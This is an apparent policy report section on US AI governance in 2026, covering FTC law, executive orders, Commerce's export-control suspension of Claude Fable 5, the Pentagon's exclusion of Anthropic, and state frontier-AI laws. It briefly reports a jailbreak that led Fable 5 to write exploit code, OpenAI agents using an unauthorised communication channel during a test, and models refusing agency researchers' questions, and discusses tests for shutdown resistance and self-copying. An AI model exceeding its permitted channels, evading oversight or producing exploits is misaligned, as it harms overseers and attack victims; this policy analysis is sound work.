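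How this applies to AI safety depends on exactly what a company says. A developer that falsely announces it has hired an independent auditor has misstated a fact, and the FTC would have a good case if business customers chose the developer partly for its safety record. Saying only that companies should have auditors is expressing an opinion, which is much harder to call deceptive, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

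Anthropic's change of policy would give the FTC a poor case for deception. A company deceives people if it promises a pause it never intends to carry out, or if it continues to advertise a pledge it has secretly abandoned. Anthropic published its new policy, so new customers could read the terms. The FTC would need evidence that the old promise was false while it was in force, and that it influenced customers' decisions to buy.

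An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The law firm expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives. AI Central says the investigation focuses on how companies disclosed incidents and contained their agents, and had been under way for weeks. If so, it began before the companies signed the accord, and a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it.

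The investigation could still test part of the deception route. If a developer told customers that its test systems were isolated when it knew they were not, the FTC could treat that as deception. The FTC could also bring an unfairness case, which requires no promise. It would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. An unfairness case about poor containment might succeed without settling whether safety promises are enforceable.

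The FTC also decides which cases to bring, and private citizens cannot sue under Section 5. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force examining how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Baker Botts reports that he has promised to enforce existing law strictly but warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors. If the FTC does not act, state attorneys general can bring similar cases under state consumer laws, and in many states customers can sue too.

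## US executive orders and export controls

The president can act on AI under existing powers, without a new law or voluntary commitments from companies. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It creates a duty for a company only if a statute lets an agency impose that duty. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills because no law authorised it.

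Four powers matter most for frontier AI:

- **Direction of agencies.** The president can tell agencies to test models or write standards, but developers need not cooperate.
- **Procurement.** The government can set conditions for the AI it buys and refuse to use a supplier.
- **The Defense Production Act.** Under this 1950 law, the government can make companies fill its orders first and demand information about industries that matter to national defence.
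- **Export control law.** The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States.

### The reporting rule of 2023 and its repeal

Section 4.2 of President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests.

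Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to train a reportable model in under two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, and at 40% of it the same run would take about 29 days. Under the cluster rule, officials could therefore learn of a site before anyone trained a reportable model there.

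Companies were legally required to report because Commerce demanded the information under the Defense Production Act. But they did not need permission to train a model, and could continue even after reporting alarming test results. Critics argued that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies, not to supervise a new commercial technology. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

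Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or cancel anything that obstructed American leadership in AI. The replacement and his December 2025 order against state AI laws both instruct federal agencies and place no duties on developers.

### The June 2026 order on early access

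Trump returned to frontier models on 2 June 2026 with the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it directs agencies to design a framework for examining powerful models early, speed up the use of AI in cyber defence and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) notes that the benchmarking process is classified. Outsiders may therefore never learn exactly which abilities bring a model within the framework.

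The order encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but does not require it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). Reports that it gives the government 30 days to review new models therefore overstate its strength. Thirty days is also a maximum and, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), is counted back from the day other partners get access, which may be well before public release. The order gives testers no power to block a model if they find something dangerous.

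An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve drugs before they are sold, but even the May draft had ruled out that model.

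Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export control law. This did not formally contradict the order, which says only that nothing in it authorises licensing.

### How Commerce took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use for hacking, to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

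At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, including Fable 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that required a licence for such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

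Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restriction the first known time the United States has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the fullest public account, traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

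Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no unusual capabilities. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

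If the tests are accurate, the Amazon report alone was a weak reason to withdraw the model. But the tests come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against them. The tests also cover only what the jailbreak had revealed so far, and officials may have worried about what more determined users could extract with the same technique.

### How the models came back

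On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It did not exempt Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite its weaker safeguards. This makes sense if officials were relying on control over who used it, because a few vetted organisations that defend computer networks pose less risk than the general public.

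Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick explained publicly that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not describe a test that another developer could prepare for.

Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects forbidden requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. According to the company, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

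The company made four commitments to the government as well:

- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help with a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear which of these Lutnick required. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. If early access was a condition, Commerce used an export order to obtain access that Trump's executive order had left voluntary for developers.

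Members of Congress asked how Commerce had reached its decision. A House letter dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), described a significant new use of export control powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

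### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike a chip sold abroad, Fable 5 stays on its server when someone in Paris queries it, and only the answer crosses the border.

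Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law covers that exchange. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits poorly because the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify a military-intelligence use.

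For users inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never see the weights or the source code, and Commerce stated in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

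Commerce could answer that access gradually leaks the technology through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from compiled software, but sharing that software with a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

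Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another basis, which is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. This could justify restricting some answers, such as detailed weapons designs, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

The case against Commerce is therefore strong where it concerns ordinary customers, but much weaker where it concerns employees who work directly with the weights. The weights are the technology, and the essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release.

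No court had to decide the question while the controls were in force. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls, so the government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action, so challengers have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

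### The request to OpenAI

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed voluntarily. Anthropic's compliance was not voluntary because it faced criminal penalties if it refused, although ARY News described both companies as complying voluntarily.

A request has no legal force, but the Fable letter gives developers a reason to comply, because one that refuses may receive a similar letter that evening. Requests are also harder to challenge in court than orders, because a customer who loses access has no government decision to contest.

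### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon used its power as a customer to put pressure on Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two then disagreed over terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. According to press reports in February 2026, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic agree.

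On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let him exclude its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a sensitive system. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth had misused the section when he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A permanent injunction blocks that designation.

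The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic under this law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail to cooperate during active operations, and held that the supplier need not intend harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

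The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the cases rested on the same facts and record.

The surviving designation affects the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic can still train models and sell them to everyone else. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the court's reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it, which is true of every AI developer and its own models.

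On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. He notes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the request was pending and the designation remained in force.

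### What these powers can stop

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 order, revoked January 2025 | Agencies, and developers through the Defense Production Act | Reports on training and tests; no power to block |
| January 2025 order | Agencies | None |
| June 2026 order | Agencies; developers may take part | Early testing; no power to block |
| Fable letter, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | No access for foreign nationals; in practice, no access for customers |
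| Request on GPT-5.6 | Nobody | Limited launch, with OpenAI's agreement |
| Supply-chain designation, since March 2026 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Exclusion from Pentagon work |

Export control law is the quickest of these tools. The Commerce Department used it to take a leading model away from its users within hours. That speed would be valuable if a model were helping attackers break into hospitals or power grids.

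But no developer can tell in advance what would trigger another letter. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for restricting its models too much. In June Commerce shut down two of Anthropic's models because the restrictions on one seemed too weak. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, because they concerned different restrictions. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily they could find it. The scale could give Commerce a published threshold, though the companies it would restrict are writing it.

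Commerce can also end the controls as quickly as it imposes them. This limits the damage if officials make a mistake, but it also allows a company to negotiate an end to them in private, without the public learning whether the danger has passed.

Export controls are also poorly suited to the risk. An American criminal could use the Amazon jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to consider checking the nationality of people who use their AI tools. If developers build such checks, a model may stay available to most Americans after the next letter.

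The Fable order was a release hold, not a development pause, because Anthropic could keep training the models' successors. But the company's foreign employees lost access, which probably slowed some internal work until the exemption of 26 June.

The Commerce Department could require licences before foreign employees handle the weights of any unreleased frontier model, and its legal authority is strongest there. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so such an order could slow development considerably. It would still fall short of a pause because American employees could continue working. The Defense Production Act also contains a power to allocate scarce materials, which a president might try to use to divert chips from a training run. No president has tested that power against an AI developer.

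### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate these scattered powers. Its name follows a September order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which changed no regulations or contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

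The new body is a committee of officials who keep their existing jobs and powers. It reports to the president, who rejects a slowdown, and to his chief of staff. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump had said he would model the body on the Space Force, but it only slightly resembles the Space Force, which Congress created by law as a branch of the military. Clayton has said the risk of not being first in AI is high.

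The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role, so its deadline is around 1 February 2027. It must also review how agencies learn of breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and propose better responses, including ones that use agencies' existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force could fix a weakness in export control letters by recommending criteria for them and a review by several agencies, so that a developer would at least know what Commerce was looking for.

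By early December the force had published no report and announced no measure against a model or developer. The clearest activity was in the departments around it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions and to act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. In December Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, was still writing about what the force had "a chance to do", in an article listed as RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

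## US state laws and the dispute over federal preemption

Frontier developers' binding duties in the United States come mainly from laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state can regulate almost any business that operates in its territory unless the federal constitution or a federal law prevents it. California's rules matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

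### What SB 1047 required and why Newsom vetoed it

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill required a developer, before training such a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown of both training runs and finished models.

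A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would check compliance every year. The state attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. If the violation caused harm or imminently threatened it, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, the penalty for a first violation could reach about $10 million.

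Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it could hold back useful innovation. He demanded rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence of how its abilities develop, as quoted in a California Assembly analysis.

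The objection about size looks weak in hindsight, because the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26. His demand for evidence is more serious, but the California Assembly (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report, which warns that although early measures may turn out to be useless, waiting for stronger evidence may leave no time to act. Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Several of the largest developers had also opposed the bill fiercely.

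### From control to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis calls it "very light-touch". Lawmakers weakened the bill during its passage by removing a duty to undergo audits and raising the revenue a company needed before the main duties applied. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

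New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
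|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 |
| Threshold | Training above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Developers of frontier models |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Yes |
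| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so bad publicity and lawsuits probably deter it more than the penalty does.

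None of the three laws lets officials block a model. SB 53 does give legal force to previously voluntary promises by requiring large developers to follow their published safety plans. But developers write these plans themselves and can weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

California's SB 53 covers more of what companies do internally than most of the EU's AI Act does. The bill requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports, because the law exempts both from the state's public records act.

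The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. CalMatters describes it as covering deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have actually happened. Under the statute, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring is also reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might fit, since OpenAI's agents used a communication channel the company had not authorised, and did so during a test that was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents never deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe was no higher than before.

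California can also apply its older laws to AI. In the week of 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its AI agents, CalMatters reports. If he wins, developers could be liable for what their agents do even where SB 53 requires nothing of them.

Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes it as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. Transformer points out that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good enough. A developer could therefore pass every year by following a weak plan.

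### California's verifiers and auditors

In 2026 California prepared for stricter checks with two laws. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an early version of the bill, says the bill sets minimum standards for any AI audit that state law requires.

The other law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, which the California Assembly describes as "super-auditors". An auditor checks compliance with a minimum standard, while a verifier can also judge whether a developer has gone beyond it. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations*. According to the California Legislature's digest, a June version gave the state's Government Operations Agency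 until 1 January 2028 to set up the system. Newsom has since told agencies to work faster.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so California regulates the auditors of AI models but does not yet require audits. Regulating auditors first has some advantages, because a duty to hire them would mean little if too few were competent and independent. But until the legislature adds that duty, a developer can avoid scrutiny by not hiring an auditor.

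### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

In September 2026, after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Newsom ordered agencies to reconsider several ideas from the bill he had vetoed. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and he released it two days later. It makes only recommendations, and California would need new legislation to acquire the powers it describes.

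The report proposes that California set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says these would apply throughout training, development and deployment, with independent testing at every stage. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, examine models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News).

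Verifiers would lose their licences if they lacked independence or expertise. The experts also want the state to consider assigning verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. Assigned auditors would not have to fear losing a client, though they would still need the company's cooperation to understand its systems. CalMatters lists other proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees.

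The proposed shutdown power, or "kill switch", would be narrow. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, and could act only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The developer would have to obey at once, but could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

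Developers would also have to prepare for such an order. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that their plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Stopping a model already running on outside servers would still be difficult, according to the report.

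The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI). Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap the development and use of RSI if it threatened catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a "ban" on RSI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's summary, however, describes a power to impose limits, which officials might never use.

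Such a cap would come closer to a development pause than anything else in these state measures. Its effect would depend on how RSI is defined. Newsom's office describes RSI as a model designing its successor "without human input", and a developer could avoid that definition by having an engineer approve each step. A limit on the computing power used for automated research would be harder to evade, and the state could set one using figures from the proposed disclosures.

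### Whether bills have followed

By 1 December 2026 lawmakers had drafted bills but not passed any. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had written legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could prepare to carry them out (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The order cannot create the shutdown power, so it can save time only if the legislature creates it.

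Newsom did not name the four lawmakers. Wolffe notes that Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a "pacing" bill. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) says Becker's bill would require large developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report that spending and accept independent verification. This requirement would shift a company's effort toward safety but would not in itself limit how fast its models improve. Lawmakers could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December, although some reports in October described Becker's bill as already introduced.

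Newsom leaves office in early January. He wanted a special session but first needed legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Most laws passed in the regular 2027 session would take effect on 1 January 2028, while a law passed in a special session takes effect 91 days after the session ends, or immediately if two thirds of each chamber approve it as urgent.

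Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, will probably make the decision. He calls the report a starting point and has promised standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list does not include a cap on RSI, the proposal most relevant to a pause, so the cap has the least certain support.

### How the shutdown power compares with the EU's

The European Commission already has the power to take a model off the market, while California's shutdown power is only a proposal. The Commission's grounds for acting are also broader, because they include breaches of the AI Act that threaten no immediate catastrophe. A withdrawal can remain in force after an emergency ends.

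California's power would apply earlier in a model's life than the Commission's. California could stop a training run or an agent that the developer used only internally, which the Commission probably cannot do. It could also act faster than the Commission can under its ordinary procedure.

Neither power would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI noticed it late and then stopped the tests itself. Even with a 48-hour reporting deadline, California officials could have learned of the break-in after the agents had stopped. A state order would be useful if a developer knew about the danger and kept going.

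It is also unclear how far a California order would reach. The state has authority over a company based in San Francisco, but that company may train its models in Texas. The company would argue that California was regulating activity in another state, which the federal constitution restricts. The Supreme Court narrowed that restriction in 2023, when it upheld a California law that set housing standards for pigs raised in other states if their pork was to be sold in California. But that law concerned sales in California, and an order to halt a computer in Texas would go further.

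### Attempts to override the states

Congress can preempt state rules on a subject even if it passes no rules of its own. An executive order alone cannot.

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year bar on state AI laws, which House Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the bar's leading supporter, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. In November, Republican leaders tried again with similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

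Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An earlier draft of the order dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House and is now at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration was wrong to let its position be shaped by people who feared state transparency laws more than catastrophic risk.

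On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a draft statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a policy statement alone cannot preempt state law, but the FTC could still persuade a court to adopt its interpretation.

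In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the original law in court, but no judge had ruled on it yet. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the change, because Colorado's governor had doubted the law from the start and the legislature had already delayed it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace much less state law. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" suggests that SB 53 would survive. California's plan for compulsory verification would probably not survive, while its shutdown power does not clearly fall into any of these areas.

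Trahan's November revision would preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal law, but it will sometimes be hard to decide which law is weaker. Suppose federal law required an annual audit and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required reports within 48 hours but no audit. A court might find the state law weaker as a whole and strike it down, but it would keep the 48-hour deadline if it compared the laws requirement by requirement.

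### One national standard or fifty

The technology industry mainly argues that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Over 90% of the estimated benefit therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

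Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a more concrete example on 1 December. Some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Small businesses would struggle most with such conflicts. These conflicts are real but have little bearing on frontier safety. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar, and the revenue threshold in California and New York excludes small companies from the main duties. A developer could meet all the reporting deadlines by following the shortest.

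Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has no comparable federal rule to replace the state laws. Displacing those laws now would leave frontier developers subject only to voluntary commitments and any action the president chose to take. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, told the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not. He also criticised a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI."

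Yet Fiefia and the country's governors would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. On 22 November the governors agreed across party lines that Washington should oversee national and international risks, and that states should govern how people use AI in fields those states already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. In principle, then, a single national rule has the broadest support on frontier safety. Preemption without a replacement would also remove the most important protections in that area.

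The harder choice is whether to accept a moderate federal law that limits the states. According to Transformer, the policy analyst Anton Leicht supported the June draft from Trahan and Obernolte despite its three-year bar. He argued that it would start building the federal expertise needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would lose time. Democrats have since won Congress, which makes a stronger bill more plausible. But Trump can veto it, and each month without a federal law adds to the delay Leicht warned about.

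Newsom has asked Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum that states can exceed. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, suggests that Congress could match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and industry would get closer to uniform rules.

### Data-centre halts

Some state and local governments have also restricted the construction of data centres, usually because of worries about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Texas's order of August 2026 is one example. It limits building within the state, not the training of models, and Texas did not adopt it as an AI safety pause.

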